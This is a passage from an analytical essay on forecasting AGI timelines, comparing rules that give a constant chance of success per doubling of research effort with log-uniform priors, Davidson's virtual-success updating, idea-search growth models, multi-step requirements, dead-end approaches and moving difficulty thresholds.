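Diminishing returns do affect whether the forecaster should think in doublings. If β were zero, as in Romer's model, each researcher-year would raise A by the same percentage and, under the power-law belief about T, would have the same chance of producing AGI.

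Suppose a field has put in 100,000 researcher-years so far, and every further 10,000 raise A by about 2%. With k = 0.5, each block of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of producing AGI. The next doubling contains ten blocks and so has a 10% chance of success, while the fifth contains 160 blocks and has an 80% chance.

The evidence that β is above zero therefore supports counting in doublings instead of researcher-years, as long as the forecaster already accepts the power law for T. Davidson used the evidence this way, observing that a constant chance per researcher-year would need β to be exactly zero, which no data support.

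### Reaching the same rule from ignorance

A forecaster can also skip the technology level and directly estimate how much research AGI will take. If T follows a power law and A follows the growth model, the required research effort also follows a power law, with k/β as its only exponent. The forecaster can start from this power law without losing anything or needing a separate value for β.

Owen Cotton-Barratt took this approach in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He wanted to help people decide which research to fund when they have little idea how hard it is. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, and creating a machine superintelligence. People may not know the cost of such tasks even to within a factor of ten. It is much easier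 to estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop, because that means doing a familiar thing many times.

Cotton-Barratt gave each problem a difficulty, D, measured in resources. In his model, researchers make no progress on a problem until they have spent D, and then they solve it completely. He acknowledged that this is a simplification, since resources differ in quality and researchers can be lucky or unlucky.

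He began with someone who knows essentially nothing about D, including its scale. This person has no reason to treat going from 100 to 200 researcher-years differently from going from 1 million to 2 million, so their belief about D should have the same shape at every scale. Only a power law has this property. Once researchers have spent some amount without success, the belief about the total they will need is a Pareto distribution, and each further doubling of the research done has the same chance of success.

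Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for AGI before him, though for a slightly different event. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that they were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. They compared this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway rather than when it takes off.

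Ignorance gives the shape of the belief but not the exponent, which is the same gap that productivity data leave in the economic version. Cotton-Barratt could see no way to work out the exponent from first principles, and suggested estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. But a list of solved problems leaves out the ones that are still open, so it makes success look more common than it is.

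It is also hard to justify assuming complete ignorance at the start of a project. Davidson points out that a Pareto distribution over years of effort gives a project that has failed for one year the same chance of success in its second year as a project that has failed for 30 years has in its next 30. People who start an ambitious project usually know that it will take more than a year or two. Cotton-Barratt similarly noted that however uncertain the total cost of achieving fusion is, everyone can see that spending another $100 today will not be enough. He also noted that a Pareto distribution implies that enough effort is certain to solve the problem, while some problems turn out to be impossible.

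### Equal chances with an upper limit

Because few people are completely ignorant, Cotton-Barratt made a weaker assumption for most of his essay. He assumed that a forecaster would put no more than about 30% probability on any tenfold range of difficulty. He also expected the forecaster's probability curve to be fairly smooth, with a single peak, on a scale where each doubling has the same width. A wide, smooth curve is nearly flat over short stretches, so neighbouring doublings have roughly equal probabilities.

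If the forecaster spreads the full 30% evenly across the doublings in a tenfold range, each doubling gets about 9%. The 9% comes directly from the 30%, which Cotton-Barratt chose as an example and said people could raise or lower.

The curve cannot be flat forever, because an endless series of equal probabilities would add up to more than 100%. Cotton-Barratt therefore approximated it with a box between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest plausible difficulty, y. This is a log-uniform prior, a starting belief that gives equal probability to each doubling of an unknown quantity within a range. The chance of success before spending z is:

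log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose the range covers ten doublings, from 1 unit of effort to 1,024. At the start, each doubling has a 10% chance of being the one that succeeds. If the first five fail, only five are left, so the sixth has a 20% chance. If the first eight fail, the ninth has a 50% chance, and if that fails too, the tenth is certain to succeed.

A log-uniform prior is therefore different from a constant chance per doubling, although both could be described as "equal chances for each doubling". The log-uniform prior gives each doubling an equal chance only as judged before the work begins. Under the power law, the next doubling has the same chance of success however much effort has already failed, because the range of greater possible difficulties is endless.

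Cotton-Barratt called the two beliefs broadly similar, since in both cases the chance from one extra unit of effort is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. That is fair when the upper limit is far away, but close to the limit the two give very different forecasts. If the range covered 100 doublings instead of ten, the chance would rise only from 1% in the first doubling to 1.05% in the sixth.

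In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt used the box to value research on fusion. He supposed that there was a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent 100 times as much as they had so far, or about 7.5% per doubling. Large errors in the upper limit have only a modest effect on this figure. If the same 50% covered a range up to 100,000 times past spending, the chance per doubling would still be 3%. He counted this as good news for anyone estimating the value of research, because they mostly have to guess how much work a problem needs.

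The box is a poor guide when people know something specific about the difficulty of the problem. Cotton-Barratt imagined a project that includes 1,000 units of routine work and a part of unknown difficulty. The project cannot succeed before 1,000 units, but it might well succeed soon afterwards if the unknown part is easy. In another of his examples, a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, but someone may find a faster one. The forecaster should expect a spike in the chance of success around 100,000 units, however uncertain the faster methods are.

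Davidson used a log-uniform prior in one of his forecasts based on computing power. His range started at an amount of computation based on what it takes to run a human brain, and ended about 20 factors of ten higher, at the computation in the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. He spread 80% of the probability evenly across this range, so each factor of ten began with 4%. The largest AI system in 2020 was 2.7 factors of ten into the range and had not produced AGI, which raised the chance for each remaining factor to about 4.5%. The forecast gave a 15% probability of AGI by 2036 if spending on computing grew slowly and 28% if it grew quickly.

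### Many problems and one problem

Cotton-Barratt's second argument, in *Theory behind logarithmic returns* (2014), is closer to the evidence on research productivity. It considers a field with many problems, each with its own difficulty and benefit. He assumed that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly across several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the field's total resources produces about the same benefit.

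In the simplest case, researchers solve a field's easiest problems first. There are about as many problems with difficulties between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, but solving the harder group takes about ten times as much work for the same number of solutions.

One of his numerical examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has a difficulty of 1, and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before. If researchers take the problems in order, they solve 36 with the first 100 units of effort, 49 with 200, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600. Every doubling adds 13 or 14 solutions. The total benefit rises smoothly even though each problem yields nothing until someone solves it.

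The order in which researchers choose problems does not matter much. If they knew the difficulty and benefit of every problem, they would start with those offering the most benefit per unit of effort, and Cotton-Barratt argued that a wide middle range would still give equal benefits per doubling. If they knew neither and worked on every problem at once, returns would fall more slowly, because the field would run out of problems and concentrate its effort on the few that remained. With 100 problems, the benefit of an extra unit of effort would fall by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, instead of halving. With 200 problems, it would fall by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubted that problems run out in most real fields, where research tends to open up more questions than it closes.

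This model can also produce the growth equation that Bloom and colleagues used. Suppose that each solution improves the technology level, A, by 1%. Fourteen solutions per doubling then raise A by about 15%, which corresponds to a β of 4.9. In this case, falling research productivity would result from many separate successes and failures, each as abrupt as AGI might be.

The flat yearly count of new drugs resembles the model's pattern. If effort grows by the same percentage each year and approvals stay level, each doubling of total effort produces about the same number of drugs. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) cites drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research as evidence for this pattern.

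Breakthroughs of widely varying difficulty can together produce smooth diminishing returns, but smooth diminishing returns don't necessarily mean that any particular breakthrough has an equal chance in each doubling. In the example with 100 problems, a problem picked at random before work began would have had about a 14% chance of being solved in each of the later doublings.

But that 14% depends on knowing that there are 100 problems. The record of solutions shows only that researchers solve about 14 per doubling. A field with 1,000 problems, each again 5% harder than the last, would have the same history up to 1,600 units of effort, with the same 90 problems solved at the same points, so no measurement of past productivity could distinguish the two fields. In the field with 100 problems, researchers would solve all ten remaining problems in the next doubling, so any unsolved problem would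 be certain to be solved. In the field with 1,000, they would solve 14 of the remaining 910, so a randomly chosen one would have a 1.5% chance.

The chosen problem might also be unlike the others. If we added a problem with a difficulty of a billion to either field, the field's record up to 1,600 units would stay the same, but the chance of solving that problem in the next doubling would be zero. Similarly, we can't use a steady count of new drugs to predict when researchers will find a cure for a particular disease.

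A forecaster can still learn a little by reasoning backwards. If the problems a field has solved varied in difficulty by many factors of ten, it is reasonable to expect the next problem's difficulty to be uncertain on a similar scale, and to think about effort in doublings. This only works if the forecaster sees AGI as one more problem of the same kind, and many forecasters expect AGI to matter far more than the field's other results. Cotton-Barratt excluded that case because his argument needs benefits that no single discovery dominates. Where one discovery does dominate, he recommended the model for a single problem of unknown difficulty. That model gives each doubling an equal chance because we don't know how hard the problem is, so it doesn't rely on the wider field's smooth returns.

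### Learning from failure

The formula at the beginning gives a constant chance per doubling because it treats k/β as known. Davidson treated the chance of success as unknown and lowered his estimate as research continued without producing AGI.

A simple case shows why failure should have this effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance per doubling is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The overall chance in the first doubling is the average, 11%. Five failures in a row are much more likely if the true chance is 2%, so after five failures the forecaster should put about 73% on that figure. The chance for the sixth doubling is then 6.8%, and after ten failures the chance for the next doubling is 4.1%. The estimate falls because the forecaster learns that the true chance is probably low, even though the true chance stays the same.

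Davidson considered every possible value of the chance instead of just two. He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years. Davidson thought this far too optimistic, because people know beforehand that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. He kept the rule's method of lowering the estimated chance after each failure but let the forecaster choose the starting chance.

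In his version, the forecaster begins as if they had already seen a number of successes, v, among a larger number of attempts. Davidson called these "virtual successes". If the starting chance is 1 in m, the imaginary record contains v successes in v × m attempts. After n real attempts have all failed, there are still v successes, but now in v × m + n attempts. Dividing one by the other gives:

chance of success on the next attempt = 1 ÷ (m + n/v)

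If the starting chance is 1 in 10 and there is one virtual success, the chance on the next attempt after 10 failures is 1 ÷ (10 + 10), or 1 in 20. After another 10 failures, it is 1 in 30. Someone who started at 1 in 20 and had seen no failures would make the same forecasts as someone who started at 1 in 10 and had seen 10 failures.

The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. In an example from *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the chance starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. With an unlimited number, the chance never changes, as under the constant rule. Davidson preferred using between half a virtual success and one.

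The next table compares three forecasters who all give the first doubling a 10% chance. One keeps the chance constant, one has a log-uniform prior covering ten doublings, and one uses Davidson's rule with one virtual success and counts each doubling as an attempt. Each row assumes that no earlier doubling produced the breakthrough.

| Doubling | Constant chance | Log-uniform, ten doublings | Davidson's rule |
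|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 6th | 10% | 20% | 7% |
| 10th | 10% | 100% | 5% |

Davidson's rule assigns a much higher probability to AGI being extremely hard. The probability that 50 doublings all fail is 15% under his rule, compared with about 0.5% if the chance is a constant 10% per doubling. A forecaster who isn't sure of the chance has to allow that it may be tiny, in which case many doublings could pass without success.

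Davidson defined an attempt as a 1% increase in total research instead of a doubling. With one virtual success, the two definitions give nearly the same results if the forecaster adjusts the starting chance to match. Davidson's central estimate for the first doubling is about 6% (roughly 1 in 17), which falls to just under 4% (about 1 in 27) after ten failed doublings.

Repeated failure raises the chance in the log-uniform column and lowers it in Davidson's. The log-uniform forecaster is sure that AGI will take no more than ten doublings, so each failure leaves fewer doublings in which it could arrive. Davidson's forecaster assumes no limit and takes each failure as a sign that AGI is harder than it seemed.

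Davidson warned against using his rule when there is a known upper limit. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI will take at least 10²⁰ calculations and is 90% confident that it will take no more than 10⁴⁰. The rule gives so much probability to extreme difficulty that it can put 90% below 10⁴⁰ only by putting more than half below 10²³. Davidson recommended a log-uniform prior in such cases.

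## Can the same diminishing returns fit other breakthrough chances?

Economists often explain diminishing returns by treating research as a search. Each attempt turns up an idea of random quality, and everyone uses the best idea found so far. The better the best idea is, the fewer new ones can beat it, so progress slows even if researchers are just as capable. This model can reproduce the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. But the chance of a breakthrough in each doubling of effort can rise, fall or stay level, depending on assumptions that the productivity data do not test.

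### The best idea so far

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), the economist Samuel Kortum wanted to explain why the United States had many more researchers than before but roughly the same number of patents a year and no faster productivity growth. In the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), he wrote that research employment had risen sixfold over four decades.

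In his model, researchers think of ways to make a product, and the quality of each idea is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for that product. The second idea has a 1 in 2 chance and the hundredth has 1 in 100, because each idea so far is equally likely to be the best. On average, 100 ideas lead to 5.2 patents, 200 to 5.9 and 400 to 6.6. Each doubling adds about 0.7 of a patent, so research has to keep growing to produce a steady flow of patents.

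Charles Jones showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that this pattern hardly depends on the shape of the distribution. After K ideas, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in K. Likewise, if we have temperatures for K days and the climate is stable, today has about a 1 in K chance of being the hottest. The shape does affect the size of the improvements.

Kortum used a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is better than x is x^(−β). Each new best idea then improves on the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. The quality of the best of K ideas grows roughly in proportion to K^(1/β). If every researcher tries one idea a year, K equals the field's cumulative research effort (R), and this relationship is the curve A = R^(1/β) from the growth model, with the same β.

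### The chance of reaching a fixed threshold

Suppose β is 3 and AGI requires an idea with a quality of 100 (both numbers are invented). The chance that any one idea is good enough is 100^(−3), or one in a million. This chance is the same for the first idea as for the millionth, because the distribution never changes.

After K failures, the next doubling contains another K ideas, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.999999^K. The table also shows the median quality of the best idea in fields that have not yet reached 100.

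| Ideas tried so far | Best idea so far | Chance that the next doubling reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 63% |

Returns diminish throughout the table. Raising the best idea from 11 to 24 takes 9,000 more ideas, and raising it from 50 to 84 takes 900,000 more. Yet the chance of a breakthrough per doubling rises from almost zero to nearly two-thirds, because each doubling adds twice as many ideas as the one before and every idea is equally likely to succeed.

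Davidson dismissed a constant chance per researcher-year partly because it would require β to be exactly zero. In this example, the chance is constant but β is 3. His conclusion depended on equal percentage gains in technology having equal chances of producing AGI, which is not true here. When the best idea has a quality of 50, only 1 new idea in 125,000 beats it, and 1 in 8 of those also reaches 100. When the best idea has a quality of 84, only about 1 in 590,000 beats it, but nearly 6 in 10 of those reach 100. In both cases, the next idea has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 100. Someone who already knows the chance per idea would therefore learn nothing about AGI from the best idea's quality.

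This result depends on each idea being a separate draw, but in real research a good idea often leads to better ones. Kortum left out these spillovers to keep the model simple and suggested adding them later.

Some breakthroughs have a constant chance per doubling in the search model. Suppose a breakthrough is any idea at least twice as good as the previous best. With a β of 3, one improvement in eight is that large, whatever the current level of technology. Improvements arrive at a steady rate per doubling, so the chance of a breakthrough is about 8% in every doubling. But most definitions of AGI, including Davidson's, compare AI with people rather than with the previous best AI, so the fixed threshold fits them better.

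### When nobody knows the chance per idea

The one-in-a-million chance was made up, and nobody knows the real figure for AGI. A forecaster might think it could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, with equal probability for each factor of ten. This is a log-uniform prior over the chance per idea.

That range covers about 20 doublings. Before research starts, the forecaster should give each doubling in the middle of the range about a 5% chance of being the one that succeeds. For example, success in the doubling that starts after 100,000 ideas is likely only if the chance per idea is somewhere around 1 in 100,000. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, researchers would almost certainly have succeeded already, and if it were 1 in 100 million, they would almost certainly fail in this doubling too. For success in the next doubling, the chance per idea would have to be around half as large,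 and the log-uniform prior makes the two ranges of chances equally probable.

The next table compares three beliefs about the chance that each idea leads to a breakthrough. The last column uses Davidson's method of learning from failure. It treats each idea as a trial and assumes a starting chance of one in a million and one virtual success.

| Ideas tried so far | Known to be one in a million | Log-uniform, judged before research starts | Log-uniform, given failure so far | One virtual success, given failure so far |
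|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 5% | 17% | 48% |

All of these forecasts fit the same β and the same history of slowing progress. The 5% stays constant only because the forecaster has no idea of the scale of the problem. If new evidence narrowed the chance that each idea produces a breakthrough to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, the chance of a breakthrough in the next doubling would rise from 2% after 10,000 failures to 33% after a million.

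The last column also levels off, but at 50%. With half a virtual success it would level off at 29%. So the unchanging yearly chance that led Davidson to reject researcher-year trials is also a constant chance per doubling, but a very high one. He acknowledged in an appendix that a forecaster could get more reasonable behaviour by dividing weight between researcher-year trials and other definitions of a trial.

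### If excellent ideas are rarer

Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution, which makes excellent ideas fairly common. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that an idea exceeds a given quality falls by a constant fraction, say half, with each extra point of quality. The best idea then improves by about one point each time the number of ideas doubles, which is a smaller percentage gain each time.

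If research effort grows exponentially, technology now improves linearly. Jones treats this as a problem because he wants to explain exponential growth. But Philippon found linear growth in total factor productivity, so the historical data do not clearly rule out this pattern.

Suppose a technology index has risen by one point per doubling, from zero, and a forecaster holds the power-law belief about the difficulty threshold (T) with k = 0.5. The chance of AGI is about 5% in the eleventh doubling, 2% in the twenty-first and 1% in the forty-first. It falls because each doubling raises the index by a smaller percentage than the last.

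A forecaster who gives each *point* the same chance of bringing AGI would get a constant chance per doubling. So with an exponential distribution, the doubling rule needs the belief about absolute gains that Davidson rejected. His preferred belief, about percentage gains, makes the chance per doubling fall. To defend the doubling rule on economic grounds, a forecaster would need to know both how rare excellent ideas are and how to spread belief about T.

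### Combining old ideas

The models so far treat each new idea as a fresh draw. Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, instead modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to make better ones. In his model, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that people never run out. He argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

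Jones added combinations to the search model. He compared technology to a cookbook containing every possible recipe from N ingredients. A recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, so there are 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. Most are useless, like chicken ice cream, an example the economist George Akerlof reportedly raised when Paul Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar.

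If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If growth in the number of researchers makes that number rise by a constant percentage each year, technology also improves by a constant percentage each year. Combining ideas therefore restores exponential growth without a Pareto distribution.

The chance of crossing a fixed threshold now rises much faster. Suppose each recipe again has a one-in-a-million chance of being good enough for AGI. Going from 5 ingredients to 10 raises the number of recipes from 32 to 1,024 and gives about a 0.1% chance of success. Going from 10 to 20 raises it to just over a million and gives a 65% chance. By 40 ingredients, success is practically certain. Technology roughly doubles each time the number of ingredients doubles, so an observer would see only steady improvement.

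How far a doubling of effort takes researchers depends on how they spend their time. If most of the work is understanding new ingredients, going from 10 to 20 ingredients might take a single doubling of effort. If researchers have to test every recipe separately, it takes ten doublings, and the chance rises no faster than in the simple search. Weitzman's emphasis on processing ideas suggests that testing is a large part of the work.

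The two versions of the model make different predictions about ordinary progress. With Kortum's Pareto distribution, valuable ideas are large improvements, and a constant number each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's illustration, that could mean 40,000 valuable ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. With combinations and an exponential distribution, each improvement is small and the yearly number has to rise.

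Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which supports the combination model. He also cites Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, who found that new combinations of existing technologies accounted for half of US patents in the 1800s and more than three-quarters in recent decades. Kortum had found a flat trend in patents, but he excluded those that originated abroad and noted that the total would have risen if he had included them. The share of inventions that companies patent may also have changed over time.

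Even a perfect count of past ideas would cover only the levels of quality that researchers have already reached. The chance that a new idea produces AGI depends on how common ideas of higher quality are. To estimate that, economists would have to extend the distribution past their data, and a Pareto and an exponential distribution that agree closely over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it.

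### Two required advances

AGI may also need more than one breakthrough. Suppose it needs two independent advances, each with a 20% chance per doubling. The chance of having made a given advance after n doublings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of having made both is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)². That is 4% after one doubling, 13% after two and 24% after three.

The next table shows the chance of completing AGI in each doubling, given that it was still incomplete at the start.

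| Doubling | One advance needed | Two advances needed | Three advances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 2nd | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 3rd | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| 5th | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 10th | 20% | 19% | 18% |

AGI as a whole does not follow the doubling rule, even though each part does. Early on, researchers probably need to make both advances in the same doubling, which has a 4% chance. After ten doublings without AGI, there is a 94% chance that they have made one of the two advances and need only the other. The chance of AGI in each doubling therefore climbs towards 20%.

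A forecaster who could see that both advances were still missing would instead give the next doubling a 4% chance of a breakthrough, no matter how many earlier doublings had failed. That chance would be 20% if the forecaster could see that one of the two advances was complete.

The chance climbs more slowly if researchers have to make the advances in order. If work on the second can't begin until the doubling after the first is made, the chance of AGI is zero in the first doubling, 4% in the second and only 14% in the tenth. If *either* advance were enough on its own, the chance would be 36% in every doubling, so the doubling rule would still hold.

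Davidson thought there were good reasons to treat AGI as a combination of achievements. It might require automating driving, teaching and consulting, or reaching human-level vision, language and planning. When he added such requirements to his calendar-year model, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because he kept the total chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research fixed, so a lower chance in the early decades meant a higher one later.

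It makes sense to hold that total fixed if the forecaster allowed for several requirements when choosing it, as Davidson said he had. A forecaster who first thinks of AGI as one advance and then discovers a second requirement should lower the total as well.

Whether the advances are independent matters as much as how many there are. If one obstacle blocks both, they will arrive together, and the chance of AGI will be 20% in every doubling. Davidson called full independence fairly unrealistic. In his model, even solving 997 of 1,000 parts would give no reason to expect the last three to be easy. We can't tell from field-wide productivity figures how many advances AGI needs or how closely their difficulties are related.

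### Research that cannot reach the threshold

Some approaches may never be able to produce AGI. In the search model, this happens when even the best possible idea falls below the threshold. Jones's result about the next best idea still applies, so the field keeps finding an average of about 0.7 improvements per doubling.

If the field were close to the ceiling, improvements would become very small and measured progress would nearly stop. But suppose quality follows the same Pareto distribution as before up to a ceiling of 1,000, and AGI needs 2,000. While the best idea has a quality of 50, this field is almost impossible to tell apart from one with no ceiling. We would estimate a β of about 3 from the data on gradual progress, even though the chance of AGI would be zero.

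Now suppose a forecaster thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being able to reach AGI at all. If it can, each doubling has a 20% chance of success. The overall chance is 10% in the first doubling. After one failure it is 9%, after five it is 5%, and after ten it is 2%, because each failure makes it more likely that the approach cannot reach AGI. Even with unlimited effort, the chance of success is only 50%.

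Davidson tested something similar by giving a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. In the calendar-year model with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year, the failure to build AGI by 2020 raised that probability only to 23%. Allowing for impossibility lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a 1 in 10 chance for the first year, the probability that AGI is impossible rose to 67%. Davidson considered so large an increase implausible and took it as a reason to choose a lower chance for the first year.

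He also argued that this probability should be fairly small, because the existence of people shows that general intelligence is possible. That argument supports AGI in general but doesn't show that any particular approach can work. Researchers can abandon an approach, though, so it is unclear what should count as a doubling of effort.

Suppose a field has put in 100,000 researcher-years, including only 5,000 on a new approach. All 10,000 of its researchers then switch to that approach for a year. The field's total rises by 10%, while the new approach's total triples. If each doubling of effort has a 10% chance of producing AGI, a forecaster who counts the whole field's effort gets a 1.4% chance of AGI that year, and one who counts only the new approach gets 15%. The second count is better if the old work was a dead end that taught researchers nothing useful, but the first may be closer if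 they learned a lot from it.

### Does a constant chance work as an average?

A defender of the doubling rule can accept all of these counterexamples. Some models make the chance rise and others make it fall, so someone who cannot tell which model is right might reasonably treat a constant chance as a rough average.

Davidson made a version of this defence, arguing that his results came mainly from his views about how hard AGI looked at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast research would grow. He expected a different model based on those views to change his probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, unless it treated AGI as unusually likely or unlikely to arrive between 2020 and 2036. He thought no one in 1956 could have justified such a model. He admitted that his argument was not conclusive.

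The next table shows how such an average behaves with four models. It gives the chance of AGI in each doubling under each model, if the earlier doublings failed. The search model has a known chance per idea, set to give 1% in the first doubling. The two-advance and dead-end models use the figures above. The last column averages all four models, starting with equal weights and shifting weight after each failure towards the models under which failure was more likely.

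| Doubling | Constant chance | Search | Two advances | Possible dead end | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 5th | 10% | 15% | 16% | 6% | 12% |
| 8th | 10% | 72% | 18% | 3% | 20% |
| 10th | 10% | 99% | 19% | 2% | 9% |
| 20th | 10% | Almost 100% | 20% | 0.3% | 3% |

The defence works fairly well for the first ten doublings. The average stays between 6% and 20%, within a factor of two of the constant 10%, even though the separate models give very different results. The search model produces the peak around the eighth doubling, which would be flatter if the chance per idea were unknown.

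After that, the average keeps falling. By the end of the tenth doubling, the model with the possible dead end has half the weight, because repeated failure was most probable under that model. No constant chance can match this decline. A forecaster cannot consistently believe both the four-model average and a constant 10% chance per doubling, because the four models together start with a one-in-eight probability that success is impossible, while under the constant chance the probability of continued failure drops below one in eight after 20 doublings and eventually approaches zero.

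Davidson illustrated the same inconsistency with a button. There is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that each press has an even chance of making one. Someone who never revises those odds gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. That implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, even though the same person believes there is a 50% chance of never hearing one. Revising the odds after each silent press resolves the inconsistency by lowering the chance for the next press.

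The average also depends on the starting chances chosen for the models. All four start with a chance between 1% and 10% for the first doubling, so their average starts near 6%. If each starting chance were ten times smaller, the average would start ten times smaller too.

For a forecaster with no reason to favour one model over another, 10% is a tolerable summary of the chance per doubling over the first ten doublings. But new evidence could make it a poor one. If researchers confirmed after seven doublings that AGI needed exactly two advances and that they had already made one, the chance for the eighth would be 20%. If they found that their approach had a ceiling below the threshold, the chance would be zero until they changed approach.

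## What if the difficulty threshold moves as understanding improves?

Every model so far assumes a fixed difficulty threshold (T), the technology level at which AGI arrives. But better understanding can lower T. A better algorithm might do the same job on a smaller computer, and cheaper chips might let a research group run an experiment that nobody could have afforded twenty years earlier. If AGI gets easier as people learn more, the chance of producing it may differ from one doubling of cumulative research effort (R) to the next.

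In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the forecast, Davidson accepted that "various factors could lead the chance of success to vary from trial to trial". A moving threshold would be one such factor.

People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a forecaster could start counting attempts at AGI in 5000 BC. *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* points out that a constant yearly chance would then make AGI as likely in an ancient year as in a modern one. Davidson avoided this by giving less weight to years when technology in general advanced slowly. With that weighting, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years.

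He also tried starting the count in 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. When he counted researcher-years, this raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 10%, and his high estimate from 15% to 25%. In both adjustments, the number of past attempts depends on progress outside AI research, but every attempt still has the same chance of success.

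### What exactly moves?

When people say that AGI has become easier or harder, they may mean that the actual requirement has changed, that researchers have revised their estimate of it, or that the definition of AGI has changed. Each change affects the forecast differently.

The real requirement is the technology level at which AGI would happen, given what else people know and can buy at the time. Under Davidson's definition, AGI must cost no more than a human, so cheaper electricity or computer chips would lower the requirement even if AI researchers discovered nothing. Higher wages would lower it too, since the human would cost more.

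Researchers' estimates of the difficulty threshold can change while the threshold itself stays the same. In 1966 Seymour Papert, a researcher at MIT, planned a summer project in which students would build a large part of a computer vision system. He wanted it to separate objects from their background and eventually to name them. Computers did not become good at naming everyday objects in photographs until the 2010s. Over those decades, researchers learned how hard the task had always been.

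A discovery like this calls for a new belief about T. In the earlier example, the diminishing-returns exponent (β) is 3 and the belief about T follows a power law with k = 0.5, which gives an 11% chance of AGI in each doubling of total effort. If researchers learned that AGI needs at least ten times the current technology level, the chance would fall to zero until total effort had grown a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and then return to 11%. If they learned instead that a fourfold improvement was certain to be enough, the chance would jump to 22% in the next doubling and keep rising until AGI became certain in the sixth.

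Forecasters should not plan on revising their estimates in a particular direction. Someone who expects to conclude in ten years that AGI is twice as hard as it looks now already has reason to believe that today. If AI researchers have a record of underestimating problems like Papert's, a forecaster should start with a higher estimate of T, but that record is not evidence that T itself is rising.

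The definition of AGI can also change. Davidson asked whether his method would make similar predictions about a grandmaster-level chess program or superintelligent AI, and accepted that similar predictions would be a problem. He expected a different goal to change both the chance he gave the first attempt of succeeding and the probability that the goal is impossible. But he chose those numbers by subjective judgement, which he admitted might not reflect a minor change in the goal.

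In the threshold model, suppose people redefine "AGI" to require twice the technology level they previously had in mind. If researchers had not yet reached the old threshold, the new one must be more than double the current level. With a β of 3, doubling the technology level takes three doublings of research effort, so the chance of AGI is zero for those three doublings and then returns to 11%.

### A threshold that moves with research effort

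Now suppose the threshold changes steadily as research accumulates:

T = T₀ × R^(−m)

Here T₀ is the threshold at the start of the forecast, when R equals 1, and m sets how quickly the threshold falls. If m is 1/3, each doubling of effort lowers the threshold by 21%. If m is negative, the threshold rises.

The technology level (A) is still R^(1/β), and AGI arrives when A reaches T. This happens when R^(1/β + m) reaches T₀. Applying the same power-law belief to T₀ gives:

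P(no AGI by R) = R^(−k(1/β + m))

chance per doubling = 1 − 2^(−k(1/β + m))

The chance still doesn't depend on how much research people have already done, so a threshold that moves in this way fits the doubling rule, but it changes the size of the chance. The table uses a k of 0.5 and a β of 3, so technology always improves by 26% per doubling.

| m | Change in threshold per doubling | Chance of AGI per doubling |
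|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Falls 21% | 21% |
| 0 | Stays the same | 11% |
| −1/6 | Rises 12% | 6% |
| −1/3 | Rises 26% | 0% |
| −1/2 | Rises 41% | 0% |

When m is −1/3, the threshold rises exactly as fast as the technology improves, so researchers make progress forever without getting closer to it. This would happen if people always reserved the term "AGI" for something ten times better than the best existing system. When m is below −1/3, researchers fall further behind with every doubling.

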